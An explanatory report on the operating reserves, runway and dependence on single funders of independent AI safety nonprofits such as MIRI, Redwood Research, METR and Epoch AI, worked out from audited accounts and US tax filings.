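# Operating reserves and funder concentration among independent AI safety nonprofits

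## What reserves, runway and dependence on a funder mean

Independent AI safety nonprofits are charities outside universities, companies and governments. They study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, test AI models for dangerous abilities, work on AI policy or train people for these jobs. Most depend on grants, and much of the grant money comes from a handful of donors. If a large donor stops giving, an organization can operate only until its reserve runs out, unless it cuts spending or finds other money. No complete survey of these organizations' finances appears to exist, so the available figures on reserves and funders cover particular organizations in particular years. The figures also vary a good deal depending on what the person reporting them counted.

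### The organizations and their funders

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving listed some of the groups it supports. Redwood Research works on safety measures that hold even when an AI model tries to subvert them. Epoch AI publishes data on trends in AI, MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact runs online courses.

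Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, is the largest funder in the field. It makes grants and advises donors. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna and Moskovitz still provide most of the money. Coefficient Giving finds and assesses the grants, but Good Ventures can decline them, and Coefficient Giving has written that it sometimes finds good opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue. A grantee can therefore lose this money if either organization decides against funding it.

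The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds for wealthy donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Outside evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and the donor decides the final amounts. Tallinn was the only donor in the 2025 round. Moskovitz joined him in the main round of 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest kept by the charitable funding platform Manifund. Longview Philanthropy advises donors who give more than $1 million a year and runs its own funds, including the private Frontier AI Fund, which makes grants at Longview's discretion.

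Some projects receive grants through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds money on their behalf. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists many examples. Money for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was to go to Rethink Priorities, and money for AI Safety Camp to a charity called Ashgro. A sponsored project usually has no audited accounts or tax filing of its own, so outsiders cannot work out its reserve from public documents.

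Few of these organizations have an endowment, which is a gift that the recipient must keep permanently, spending only the income it earns. The field is young. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its first work in it to 2015, and Epoch AI and BlueDot Impact both began in 2022. Funders also tend to give money to be spent within a set period, as Coefficient Giving did in 2025 with a three-year grant for BlueDot Impact's general costs. The audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research and outreach group, list no money that donors wanted it to keep permanently.

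Fee income is small for another reason. Coefficient Giving argues that AI companies spend too little on safety because they collect the rewards of new capabilities at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people. It adds that nobody has much commercial reason to produce public data like Epoch AI's. Coefficient Giving was looking for more donors at the time and had an interest in stressing the gap. The Berkeley institute's accounts are at least consistent with the argument. In 2025 the institute earned about $620,000 from books and from sharing its office, and spent $7.7 million.

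### Reserves and runway

An operating reserve is money that an organization can spend on any purpose if its income stops. People usually state it in months of spending. A good measure is the liquid unrestricted reserve, which is cash and investments minus both short-term debts and money that donors have tied to a purpose or a period. The bank balance is a poor guide because the organization may owe part of it to others, and donors may have restricted another part.

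Some of the money a nonprofit holds is donor-restricted, which means that donors have limited how it can be used. At the end of 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held $192,911 that donors had given for the Eisenstat Research Program, and it could not spend this on its other work. US nonprofits split their net assets (everything they own minus everything they owe) into a part with donor restrictions and a part without. The unrestricted part can overstate the reserve because it can include furniture and office improvements, which can't be used to pay salaries. The notes to audited accounts may give a better estimate. The institute's note on liquidity starts from its financial assets and subtracts the restricted money, but it still counts donations not yet received and some cryptocurrency, and it does not subtract short-term debts.

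A committed but unpaid grant, which a funder has promised but not yet transferred, doesn't count toward the liquid unrestricted reserve, however likely the payment is. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced its 2025 round, more than half of the recommended money was still undistributed, and roughly another quarter was matching pledges, which pay out only as other donors give. SFF also warned that some recommendations might never become grants, for instance if Tallinn found them too difficult to finalize. A funder's overall budget is an even weaker promise. PwC's *The basic accounting* describes a foundation whose board votes to give away $1 million and choose the recipients later. The foundation records no grant on the day of the vote because no recipient has a claim to the money yet.

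Runway is the time until the money runs out at a stated rate of spending. In its basic form:

runway in months = liquid unrestricted reserve ÷ monthly spending

A hypothetical organization has $3 million in cash and investments, of which donors have restricted $1 million to particular projects. It also has $200,000 in unpaid bills, so its liquid unrestricted reserve is $1.8 million. It spends $300,000 a month, which gives it a runway of six months.

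Its director could give other answers in good faith. If she expects donations of $100,000 a month to continue, the reserve has to cover only $200,000 a month and lasts nine months. If she also counts the restricted $1 million, the money lasts 14 months. If she instead plans to hire, and assumes a budget of $450,000 a month with no new income, the reserve lasts four months. Runway figures are hard to compare without their assumptions.

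The basic formula can understate runway because it leaves out restricted money, which still pays for the projects donors chose and so reduces what the general budget has to cover. It can also count rent twice, because US accounts list the coming year's payments on a long lease as short-term debt, and the same rent is also included in monthly spending. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the lease made up $465,557 of the $515,551 in short-term debts at the end of 2025. The error is small there because the lease amount is less than one month of the institute's spending, but it would matter for an organization with an expensive office and a thin reserve.

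### How US accounts treat multi-year and conditional grants

Reserves are measured on a given day. Income is harder to interpret, because a US nonprofit that follows generally accepted accounting principles often records a grant as income long before the money arrives. When it records the grant depends on whether the grant is conditional. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets these rules, clarified them in June 2018.

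According to PwC's *Conditions on contributions*, a grant is conditional only if the agreement sets a barrier the recipient must overcome before it is entitled to the money, and gives the funder a right to take back or withhold the money if the recipient fails. If either part is missing, the grant is unconditional and the recipient records all of it as income at once. Neither a schedule of yearly payments nor a duty to send reports makes a grant conditional. *Why the Distinction Matters*, a guide from the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies, gives the example of a foundation that promises $500,000 over five years for an education program. If the agreement contains no barrier, the foundation records the full $500,000 as an expense in the first year. If the foundation may stop paying whenever the program enrolls fewer than 200 students a year, it records the expense only as the program meets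 that target. Recipients generally record the matching income at the same time.

Matching grants are a common type of conditional grant. In PwC's example, a foundation promises an opera company $100,000 if the company raises $100,000 elsewhere by the end of its fiscal year. The company doesn't record the grant until it has raised the money. If the foundation pays $50,000 early, the company must record a $50,000 debt, because it may have to return the cash. An analyst who looked only at the bank balance would overstate the company's reserve. SFF's matching pledges seem to work the same way. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of which $1,392,000 was a matching pledge.

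The effect on yearly results can be large. Suppose a funder promises an organization $6 million in three yearly instalments of $2 million. Other donors give $1 million a year, and the organization spends $3 million a year.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from the large grant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Cash from other donors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Spending | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
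| Result if the grant is unconditional | +4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Result if each instalment has a condition, met that year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The organization's cash in equals its cash out every year, and it is as healthy in the second year as in the first. But with an unconditional grant, it reports a surplus of $4 million followed by two deficits. In practice the surplus would be somewhat smaller, because accountants discount payments due after more than a year and allow for the chance that the donor never pays. *How Can I Explain the Bottom-Line Budget Impact of Multi-Year Grants?* (2021), a column on the website Nonprofit Accounting Basics, answers an executive director who asks how to explain such a deficit to her board. It suggests adding two lines to the budget that move the income into the years when it is used, and notes that accounting principles do not allow those lines. An organization's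 internal budget and its formal accounts can therefore show different results for the same year and both be correct.

A condition determines whether the organization has any income to record yet, while a restriction limits how or when it may use income it has already recorded. An unconditional promise payable in later years generally carries an implied time restriction, so in the example $4 million of the first year's income would go into the restricted part of the accounts. Nonprofit Accounting Basics notes that the restriction on each instalment lapses on its due date even if the donor has not yet paid. The unrestricted part would then break even in all three years, and the surplus and deficits would appear only in the restricted part and the total.

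A nonprofit's unrestricted reserve can be misleading because it can grow while the nonprofit's total net assets shrink. At the end of 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held $6.1 million that it could not use until a later period. It had evidently already received the money, since donors owed it only $58,359 at that date. The restriction lapsed during 2025, and the money became unrestricted. As a result, the institute's unrestricted accounts for 2025 show a surplus of $3.0 million, although the organization as a whole ran a deficit of $3.1 million.

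### Funder share and the concentration index

A funder share is the percentage of an organization's income that comes from one funder over a stated period. The period matters because of the accounting rules just described. In the example above, the large funder's share of recorded income is 86 percent in the first year, zero in the second and 67 percent over all three years. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source. An organization could meet that goal in one year's accounts even if well over half its income came from one funder over the life of a grant.

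The largest share leaves out how the remaining income divides among other funders. The concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, takes in all of them. To calculate it, write each share as a fraction, square it and add up the squares. For an organization that receives 70 percent of its income from one funder, 20 percent from a second and 10 percent from a third:

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

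The index is 1 when one funder gives everything and 0.1 when ten funders give equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. Here that number is about 1.9, so although the organization has three funders, its income is slightly more concentrated than if two funders each gave half. Because the shares are squared, large ones dominate the index, and adding several small donors barely changes it.

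Both the shares and the index depend on how a funder is defined. The ultimate donor is the person or family whose money is given, even if a fund or foundation passes it on. Suppose the 70 percent came from Good Ventures through Coefficient Giving, and the 20 percent from Moskovitz through the 2026 SFF round. Counted by ultimate donor, the shares become 90 and 10 percent, and the index rises from 0.54 to 0.82. Counting this way can also lower the index, because Coefficient Giving now directs money from donors besides Good Ventures, and a grant it recommends may come from one of them. If a list of grants names only the intermediary, the ultimate donor's share is an estimate.

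## What audited accounts and tax filings show about reserves

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publishes audited accounts detailed enough for an outsider to calculate its liquid unrestricted reserve. The figures below for Redwood Research and other groups come from Form 990, a return that larger US charities file with the tax authority every year. A full Form 990 can be nearly as detailed as audited accounts, but websites often republish only a summary. None of the filings used here is later than 2024.

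### MIRI's reserve at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025 MIRI could have operated for about 17 months at that year's rate of spending, with no new income.

| | 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cash | $2,188,006 |
| Investments | $9,344,901 |
| Short-term debts | −$515,551 |
| Donor-restricted money | −$195,310 |
| **Liquid unrestricted reserve** | **$10,822,046** |
| Spending in 2025 | $7,655,642 |
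| Average spending per month | $637,970 |
| **Months of spending covered** | **17.0** |

Using unrestricted net assets from the balance sheet instead gives $12.17 million, or 19 months. Most of the extra $1.35 million would be of little use in an emergency. It includes $689,000 for the right to use MIRI's leased office, $419,000 in donations not yet received, and $227,000 in equipment and office improvements. The total also includes $196,000 in cryptocurrency, which MIRI could sell. The liquidity note in MIRI's 2025 accounts gives a figure between the two, $11.95 million, or just under 19 months.

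The assumed rate of spending has a much larger effect than these differences. In an appeal for donations that December, MIRI (2025) projected a median budget of $8 million for 2026, and more than $10 million at the upper end. The same reserve would last 16 months at $8 million a year and 13 months at $10 million. Counting expected income lengthens the estimate. MIRI's operations used $4.8 million in cash during 2025, net of donations, book sales and other receipts. At that rate, the reserve would last 27 months.

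The right rate is hard to determine because 2025 was an unusual year. MIRI was promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by its president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Salaries fell from $4.31 million in 2024 to $3.86 million, but advertising costs rose from $250 to $350,309 and payments to contractors doubled to $1.46 million. MIRI could presumably cut some of this spending without dismissing anyone. But it was planning to hire, so its 2025 costs are probably a reasonable guide to what it would need if it kept its staff and some of its campaigns.

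The reserve also depends on the stock market. MIRI's auditors class all $9.34 million of its investments as equity securities, although a year earlier MIRI (2024) had described a mix of stocks and bonds. A 20 percent fall in their value would cut the reserve by $1.9 million, or about three months of spending. In 2022, MIRI's investments lost $2.1 million after dividends and interest, which was nearly five months of spending at the time.

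### How MIRI's reserve changed from 2022 to 2025

MIRI had far more money three years earlier. The table combines its accounts for 2023, 2024 and 2025, each of which also gives the previous year's figures.

| $ million, end of year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and investments | 23.60 | 19.65 | 14.78 | 11.53 |
| Short-term debts | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Money restricted to a later period | 11.09 | 8.59 | 6.09 | 0 |
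| Money restricted to a purpose | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Liquid unrestricted reserve | 11.96 | 10.45 | 7.99 | 10.82 |
| Spending during the year | 5.36 | 7.10 | 6.48 | 7.66 |
| Months covered by the reserve | 27 | 18 | 15 | 17 |
| Months covered if money for later periods counts | 52 | 32 | 26 | 17 |

MIRI's liquid unrestricted reserve grew by $2.8 million in 2025, even though its cash and investments fell by $3.2 million. The reserve grew because donor restrictions ended that year on $6.41 million, nearly all of it the time-restricted money mentioned earlier. If those restrictions had remained, MIRI's unrestricted net assets would have fallen by $3.4 million.

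The restriction seems to have followed a schedule. MIRI's 2023 accounts show that the amount restricted to later periods fell by exactly $2.5 million that year. It fell by the same amount in 2024, and the remaining $6.1 million became available in 2025. If MIRI knew these dates in advance, it could plan on having the money in time. At the end of 2024, it had 15 months of unrestricted money, and the $6.1 million was due to become available well before that ran out. The last row of the table therefore describes MIRI's position in those years better, and it falls steadily from 52 months to 17.

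MIRI paid for most of its spending from 2022 to 2025 out of reserves built from earlier donations. It spent $26.6 million over those four years and recorded $5.7 million in new donations and grants, or 21 percent of its spending. In 2024 the share was 9 percent. Investment returns added $2.6 million over the four years, net of a loss in 2022. MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025 because donors had given generously in 2020 and 2021.

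MIRI's public figures for its reserves in this period included money that donors had restricted to later periods. MIRI aims to hold at least two years of spending, and in early 2024 it expected to fall below that level by the end of the year. That December, it wrote that it would instead have $16 million, enough for just over two years. It attributed the change to lower spending than expected and a good year for its investments.

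The 2024 audit was less favorable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ended the year with $14.97 million in total financial assets, including restricted money and donations not yet received. MIRI had projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024 but spent $6.48 million, which could explain most of the shortfall. Its 2025 spending also exceeded its forecast of $6.5 million to $7 million. At the 2025 rate, its assets at the end of 2024 would have lasted 22 months, slightly less than its two-year target. The error is modest for a forecast, but MIRI is a careful organization with a finance team and good records, which suggests that other groups' statements about runway could easily be off by a few months.

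### The 2025 fundraiser and the gifts of 2026

MIRI based its fundraising target on its reserve policy. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more. Two years at its median budget of $8 million a year would cost $16 million, so MIRI set out to raise the remaining $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had agreed to match the first $1.6 million, which left $4.4 million to raise from other donors.

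About 350 donors gave $1.80 million to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, and matching funds brought the total to $3.40 million, or 57 percent of the target, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026). MIRI nevertheless called it the strongest fundraiser in its history. At MIRI's 2025 rate of spending, the direct donations would cover less than three months, and the total including the match would cover about five.

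More than 70 percent of the direct donations arrived on or after 25 December, and almost a third arrived on the last day of the year. An organization that relied on such donations to replace a large funder might not know until January whether it could keep its staff. MIRI suggested that falling cryptocurrency prices had reduced donations, since cryptocurrency holders had given it a lot of money in earlier booms. If share prices fell at the same time, MIRI could lose part of its reserve when its donors had less to give.

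Two gifts then closed the gap. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January 2026, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. MIRI wrote that these gifts and the fundraiser had "roughly tripled" its reserves.

Its own figures support a somewhat smaller increase. The fundraiser and the two gifts total $16.3 million. Together with the $10 million that MIRI had expected to hold without them, this makes $26.3 million, or 2.6 times that expected amount.

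The audited accounts lead to a similar result after adjusting for donations that had already arrived by the end of the year. MIRI recorded $1.94 million in unrestricted donations and grants in 2025. This is little more than the fundraiser's direct donations, so the accounts almost certainly include those donations but leave out the $1.6 million match. Donors still owed $419,000 on 31 December. If most of that was for the fundraiser, perhaps $1.4 million of the direct donations had been paid by then. Subtracting $1.4 million from the audited reserve of $10.8 million gives a starting point of $9.4 million. Adding the full $16.3 million brings the reserve to about $25.7 million, or 2.7 times the starting point. MIRI was also spending while the gifts came in, and four months at the 2025 rate would have used about $2.6 million and reduced the multiple to 2.5. MIRI's claim is therefore a generous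 rounding, and it would be safer to say that its reserves grew to about two and a half times their starting level.

The improvement is still very large. The audited reserve, the match and the two gifts come to $25.3 million. From the start of 2026, that would last 38 months with spending of $8 million a year, or 30 months with $10 million, both above MIRI's two-year target. But about 61 percent of the new money came from Moskovitz, who also provides much of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes. About 350 people gave 11 percent.

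MIRI's latest audited accounts do not include these gifts. The auditors signed the accounts on 15 July 2026, months after the gifts, but the balance sheet is dated 31 December 2025 and the notes do not mention them. Anyone relying on the audit alone in July would have concluded that MIRI had 17 months of reserves, when it probably had about twice as much.

### Redwood Research from 2021 to 2024

Redwood Research's tax returns show how a reserve can shrink while the number of months it covers rises sharply. The figures come from *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings.

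| | Revenue, $ million | Spending, $ million | Net assets at year-end, $ million | Months of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13.90 | 2.34 | 11.56 | 59 |
| 2022 | 12.05 | 12.76 | 10.85 | 10 |
| 2023 | 10.04 | 12.59 | 8.30 | 8 |
| 2024 | 0.02 | 2.92 | 6.50 | 27 |

Redwood's 59-month reserve in 2021 means little because the organization began that year and received a large sum before it had built up its staff. In 2024, its revenue was only $22,060 and its net assets fell by 22 percent, but its reserve covered more than three times as many months as a year earlier because spending fell by 77 percent.

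Siviq, a website that republishes tax returns, gives a breakdown of spending from Redwood's full 2024 return.

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organizations | 5.10 | 0.68 | 4.42 |
| Pay and benefits | 3.71 | 0.84 | 2.87 |
| Everything else | 3.78 | 1.40 | 2.38 |
| Total | 12.59 | 2.92 | 9.67 |

Much of the fall came from Redwood's separation from Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. Redwood's 2022 return, excerpted in Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, describes running the office as part of Redwood's mission. In June 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $3 million for Constellation and described it as a Redwood project. People from roughly 20 organizations worked there at the time, including some Open Philanthropy staff. Cause IQ, a database of US nonprofits, lists 2023 as the year Constellation became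 a separate charity. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation General Support*, on a later grant of $3.2 million, calls it an independent research center.

Nate Thomas, who co-founded Redwood and ran it for two years, became chief executive of Constellation, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. He remained chair of Redwood's board. In 2023 Redwood paid him $183,333 and a related organization paid him $91,091, which matches his listed pay in Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc*. In 2024 Constellation paid him $274,975 and Redwood paid him nothing.

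The separation was expensive for Redwood in accounting terms. Its 2024 return records a transfer to Constellation of $250,000 in cash and $429,955 in office improvements as part of handing over the program. Redwood reported no other grants that year. Its $5.1 million in grants in 2023 probably also went largely to Constellation, which recorded revenue of nearly $6 million that year. However, Redwood's 2024 return does not list the recipients of the 2023 grants.

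Lower grantmaking accounts for a little under half of the fall in spending. Excluding grants, Redwood's costs still fell from $7.5 million to $2.2 million. Some of these costs must have been for the office, but Redwood also shrank as a research group. Its 2023 return lists four technical staff who left between June and November of that year, and Redwood had only six employees in 2024. The returns do not show how much of the fall in pay came from researchers and how much from office staff.

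The figure of 8 months for 2023 is misleading because it divides Redwood's net assets by a year of spending that included the cost of an office it was giving up and millions of dollars in grants that it would not repeat. At Redwood's actual 2024 rate of spending, the same net assets would have covered 34 months. An outsider with only the 2023 figures might have expected Redwood to run out of money in the summer of 2024 if its income stopped. Redwood's income almost stopped in 2024, but it still had $6.5 million at the end of the year.

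The 2023 figure has a second problem, in the other direction, because Redwood held only $5.6 million in cash at the end of that year. Most of its remaining assets were a $6.0 million item labeled "other", and it also had $3.7 million in "other" debts. The 2024 return does not explain either amount. The liquid unrestricted reserve was $1.9 million, or about two months of 2023 spending, if all the "other" debts were due within a year, and $5.6 million, or about five months, if none were. Part of the "other" assets was probably money that Constellation owed Redwood, because the return describes the $426,334 left in that category a year later that way. Redwood's cash and savings also rose during 2024 despite the lack of revenue, so it must have turned some of the "other" assets into cash.

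By the end of 2024 Redwood's balance sheet was much simpler, with $6.06 million in cash and savings, $63,221 in debts and no donor-restricted money. Its liquid unrestricted reserve was therefore $6.0 million, enough to cover 25 months of spending at that year's rate, or 32 months if the single transfer to Constellation is excluded. About a fifth of the spending went to three companies that supplied computing power and access to AI models, and Redwood could probably have cut those costs faster than its payroll.

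Redwood's 2024 return calls for some caution because the accounts were unaudited and the return includes an unexplained $1.1 million increase in net assets, labelled "Book/tax GAAP adjustment". The cash balance is some evidence that the reserve was real, but the year's income and spending alone do not explain the change in net assets.

The near absence of revenue may reflect Redwood's spending of grants it had recorded as income in earlier years, rather than a loss of funder support. Open Philanthropy had given it $5.3 million for general support in 2023. Still, Redwood recorded no promised grants awaiting payment at the end of 2024. A later grant to Redwood of more than $70 million makes its 2024 reserve a poor guide to its present position.

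### Reserves at other organizations

Tax filings for METR and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund show smaller reserves. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what advanced AI models can do, and the Action Fund promotes federal and state policies to reduce large-scale risks from AI. METR's 2024 figures come from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, and the Action Fund's come from Siviq. The table compares both with MIRI and Redwood.

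| | Year-end | Spending, $ million | Net assets, $ million | Months covered by net assets | Months covered by liquid unrestricted reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2025 | 7.66 | 12.37 | 19 | 17 |
| MIRI | 2024 | 6.48 | 15.24 | 28 | 15 |
| Redwood Research | 2024 | 2.92 | 6.50 | 27 | 25 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2024 | 2.39 | 1.76 | 9 | Unknown |
| METR | 2024 | 8.23 | 5.40 | 8 | Unknown |

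At the end of 2024, net assets at these four organizations covered between 8 and 28 months of spending. Four organizations are too few to represent the field, and the table has no figures for FAR.AI, the Alignment Research Center, Palisade Research, Lightcone Infrastructure, MATS, Epoch AI or any British charity. MIRI and Redwood had both been spending down large earlier gifts, so they may have held larger reserves than is usual, but no broader set of figures is available for comparison.

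The estimate that METR's reserve would last 8 months could be too high. Its net assets at the end of 2024 exactly equal its surplus for the year, so it began the year with no net assets. The filing also lists six people who each received between about $50,000 and $95,000 from a related organization in 2024, in addition to their pay from METR. METR's work may therefore have moved into a new legal entity during the year. If so, the filing covers less than a full year of spending on that work, and the reserve would last less than 8 months at the full rate.

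The Action Fund grew so fast that its past spending was almost useless for estimating how long its reserves would last. It spent about $139,000 in 2023 and $2.4 million in 2024. Its net assets at the end of 2023, about $580,000, would have covered 50 months at the 2023 rate of spending but less than three at the 2024 rate. Redwood was shrinking, so its past spending understated how long its reserves would last. For an organization that is changing size, next year's budget would give a much better estimate, but tax returns do not include one.

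### What tax filings leave out

Tax return summaries usually give total net assets without separating out donor-restricted money. At the end of 2024, MIRI appeared to have 28 months of reserves based on total net assets, but its liquid unrestricted reserve covered only 15 months. METR's $5.4 million could also include restricted money or grants that had not yet arrived. A full Form 990 separates these amounts, which is why a liquid figure is available for Redwood. ProPublica links to the full filings where it can and warns that its summaries include only part of the data in them.

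Summaries can also contain plain errors. Lucido Data lists Constellation's spending as $0 in both 2023 and 2024, although the same page lists salaries of more than $200,000. The software that extracted the figures probably missed the relevant line. The page also shows Constellation's total assets rising from $4.5 million to $18.3 million, but that figure doesn't subtract debts. Redwood, for example, had total assets of $12.0 million in 2023 but net assets of $8.3 million. Constellation's months of reserves therefore can't be sensibly calculated from the summary.

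A tax return covers one legal entity, but an organization's money may be spread over several. The Action Fund is separate from the Center for AI Safety, which has revenue of about $10.2 million according to Lucido Data. The Action Fund's nine months of net assets are therefore a poor guide to how long the two could continue together. Whether either could lawfully use the other's money would depend on their tax status and on what donors had allowed.

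Money that passes through one nonprofit to another also distorts the calculation. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on risks to humanity's survival, spent $7.57 million in 2024, including a $1.52 million sub-grant to MATS Research, according to Siviq. Such payments increase the first organization's recorded spending, so its reserve appears to cover fewer months than it would if the organization had to pay only its own staff and costs. MATS would then record the same money as spending a second time, in its own accounts.

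Tax returns do not usually identify a nonprofit's donors. Redwood's 2024 return includes a list of large contributors, but the public version withholds their names and the amounts they gave. A return can therefore show the size of a reserve but not how quickly the organization might need it if one donor stopped giving.

The age of the filings may be the biggest difficulty in judging current reserves. Constellation filed its 2023 return on 15 November 2024, according to Cause IQ, more than ten months after the year ended. By October 2026 the balances in the table for METR, Redwood and the Action Fund were 21 months old. If METR had received no more money after the end of 2024 and kept spending at the same rate, its reserve would have run out around the end of August 2025. Although the filing is good evidence of METR's reserve at the end of 2024, it is almost no evidence of what METR holds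 now.

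## How far single organizations depend on one funder

The damage from losing a funder depends on the share of the organization's income that funder provided. Outsiders can look for that share in audited accounts, donor lists that organizations choose to publish, and Schedule A of the US tax return. All three are incomplete, and Schedule A can be badly misleading.

Audited accounts often include a note on concentrations, which gives the share of revenue from any very large donor. The note usually omits the donor's name and covers only one year, so a multi-year grant can distort the share. Donor lists give names, and sometimes amounts and dates, but each organization decides what to include and may leave out whole kinds of income.

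Schedule B of the tax return lists large contributors. In its *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lets most charities omit contributors' names and addresses from the public copy. The amounts are in principle public and would be enough to calculate the largest donor's share, but they can also be missing, as in Redwood's case.

### The public support test

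US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations, and private foundations face stricter rules. A charity uses Schedule A to show that it is a public charity. One way to do so is to pass the public support test. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) cover many special cases, but the main steps are these:

1. The charity adds up its support for the current year and the four years before it. Gifts, grants and investment income count as support. Fees for work that advances its mission do not.
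2. It calculates 2 percent of that total.
3. It counts the gifts of each private donor, whether a person, a company or a private foundation, only up to that 2 percent. Donors must combine their gifts with those of their spouses, certain other relatives and entities they control.
4. It adds grants from governments and from other publicly supported charities, which count in full.
5. It divides the result by total support. If the answer is at least one-third, the charity passes for that year and the next.

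Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), a guide from a nonprofit law firm, explains that the 2 percent limit requires charities to have support from many different sources. A single donor can still easily get around the limit by giving through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity called the sponsor. The donor pays money in and later recommends grants, but the sponsor legally makes them. Sponsors are generally publicly supported charities, so their grants count in full as public support.

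Suppose a charity received $10 million over five years, of which $7 million came from one foundation, $1 million from one wealthy person and $2 million from many small donors. The 2 percent limit is $200,000.

| $ million | Given | Counted if the foundation pays directly | Counted if the $7 million comes through a donor-advised fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 7.0 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| Wealthy donor | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
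| Small donors | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 2.4 | 9.2 |
| **Public support** | | **24%** | **92%** |

The charity fails the one-third test in one case and passes easily in the other, but in both it would lose 70 percent of its income if the foundation stopped funding it. A high score is therefore not evidence that a charity has many funders.

A charity can also score low without depending heavily on any one donor. If ten unrelated donors each gave $1 million, the charity could count only $200,000 from each and would score 20 percent. That is lower than the 24 percent in the example, although losing any one donor would cost it only a tenth of its income.

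A charity with public support between 10 percent and one-third can still qualify under the facts-and-circumstances test. It has to explain in Schedule A why it is publicly supported in substance. The IRS looks for continuous fundraising from the public, a board that represents broad public interests, and services the public can use. In *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, the IRS uses the example of a charity at 15 percent and tells it to describe such facts. The charity at 24 percent could do the same.

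A charity that gets less than 10 percent of its support from the public cannot qualify this way. It may still qualify as a public charity on other grounds, for example by operating to support another public charity. Otherwise it becomes a private foundation and has to file a different return, on which the names of its large contributors are public.

Many AI safety nonprofits are too young to have reported a percentage under the test. For its first five tax years, a charity ticks a box instead. Redwood, which started in 2021, would normally publish its first figure in its 2026 return. METR's current legal entity seems to date from 2024, which would put its first figure in its 2029 return.

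Older charities may leave "unusual grants" out of the percentage. These are large, unexpected gifts from people with no close connection to the charity. A charity could receive most of its money from such grants and still report a healthy percentage. It must list the amount of each one at the back of Schedule A, so readers can also check there for dependence.

### Epoch AI

The *Funders* page on Epoch AI's website lists gifts of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts and dates. The gifts with stated amounts total $50.1 million between June 2022 and October 2026. Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million of this, or 96 percent.

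| $ million | Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.96 | 0 | 100% |
| 2023 | 7.11 | 0.10 | 99% |
| 2024 | 4.13 | 0.08 | 98% |
| 2025 | 8.57 | 1.39 | 86% |
| 2026, to October | 26.07 | 0.65 | 98% |
| **Total** | **47.85** | **2.21** | **96%** |

The most recent grant, of $22.7 million in October 2026, makes up 45 percent of the total. It has little effect on Coefficient Giving's share, which would be 93 percent without any of that month's gifts. That share was lowest in 2025, mainly because three individuals gave a total of $1.2 million that January. Epoch lists no general support from any of the three since then, and its other named donors gave $646,000 in 2026.

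These shares give a concentration index of 0.91, equivalent to about 1.1 equal funders. Epoch names nine donors, but the stated gifts from the eight smaller ones total only about $500,000 a year on average.

The list gives the date of each gift but not the years it is meant to cover. Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant may have to last for several years, so the yearly figures show when donors gave rather than Epoch's income in each year. The five-year total is a better guide to how far Epoch depends on one funder.

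The list omits smaller gifts to Epoch and gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. It names contract clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK government and the investment firm Bridgewater, but not the amounts they paid. Epoch says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so its contract income could be substantial.

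The missing income would have to total almost $10 million over the period to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to 80 percent, and more than $45 million to bring it down to half. Epoch writes that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Coefficient Giving's share of all Epoch's income therefore seems likely to be between 80 and 96 percent, although only Epoch's accounts could show the exact figure.

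The public support test would be a poor measure of this dependence. Based on the listed gifts alone, Epoch would score about 6 percent if a private foundation had paid all of Coefficient Giving's share, too low even for the fallback, but 100 percent if the same money had come through a donor-advised fund. Epoch's actual score would depend on its full income and on which legal entity paid each grant.

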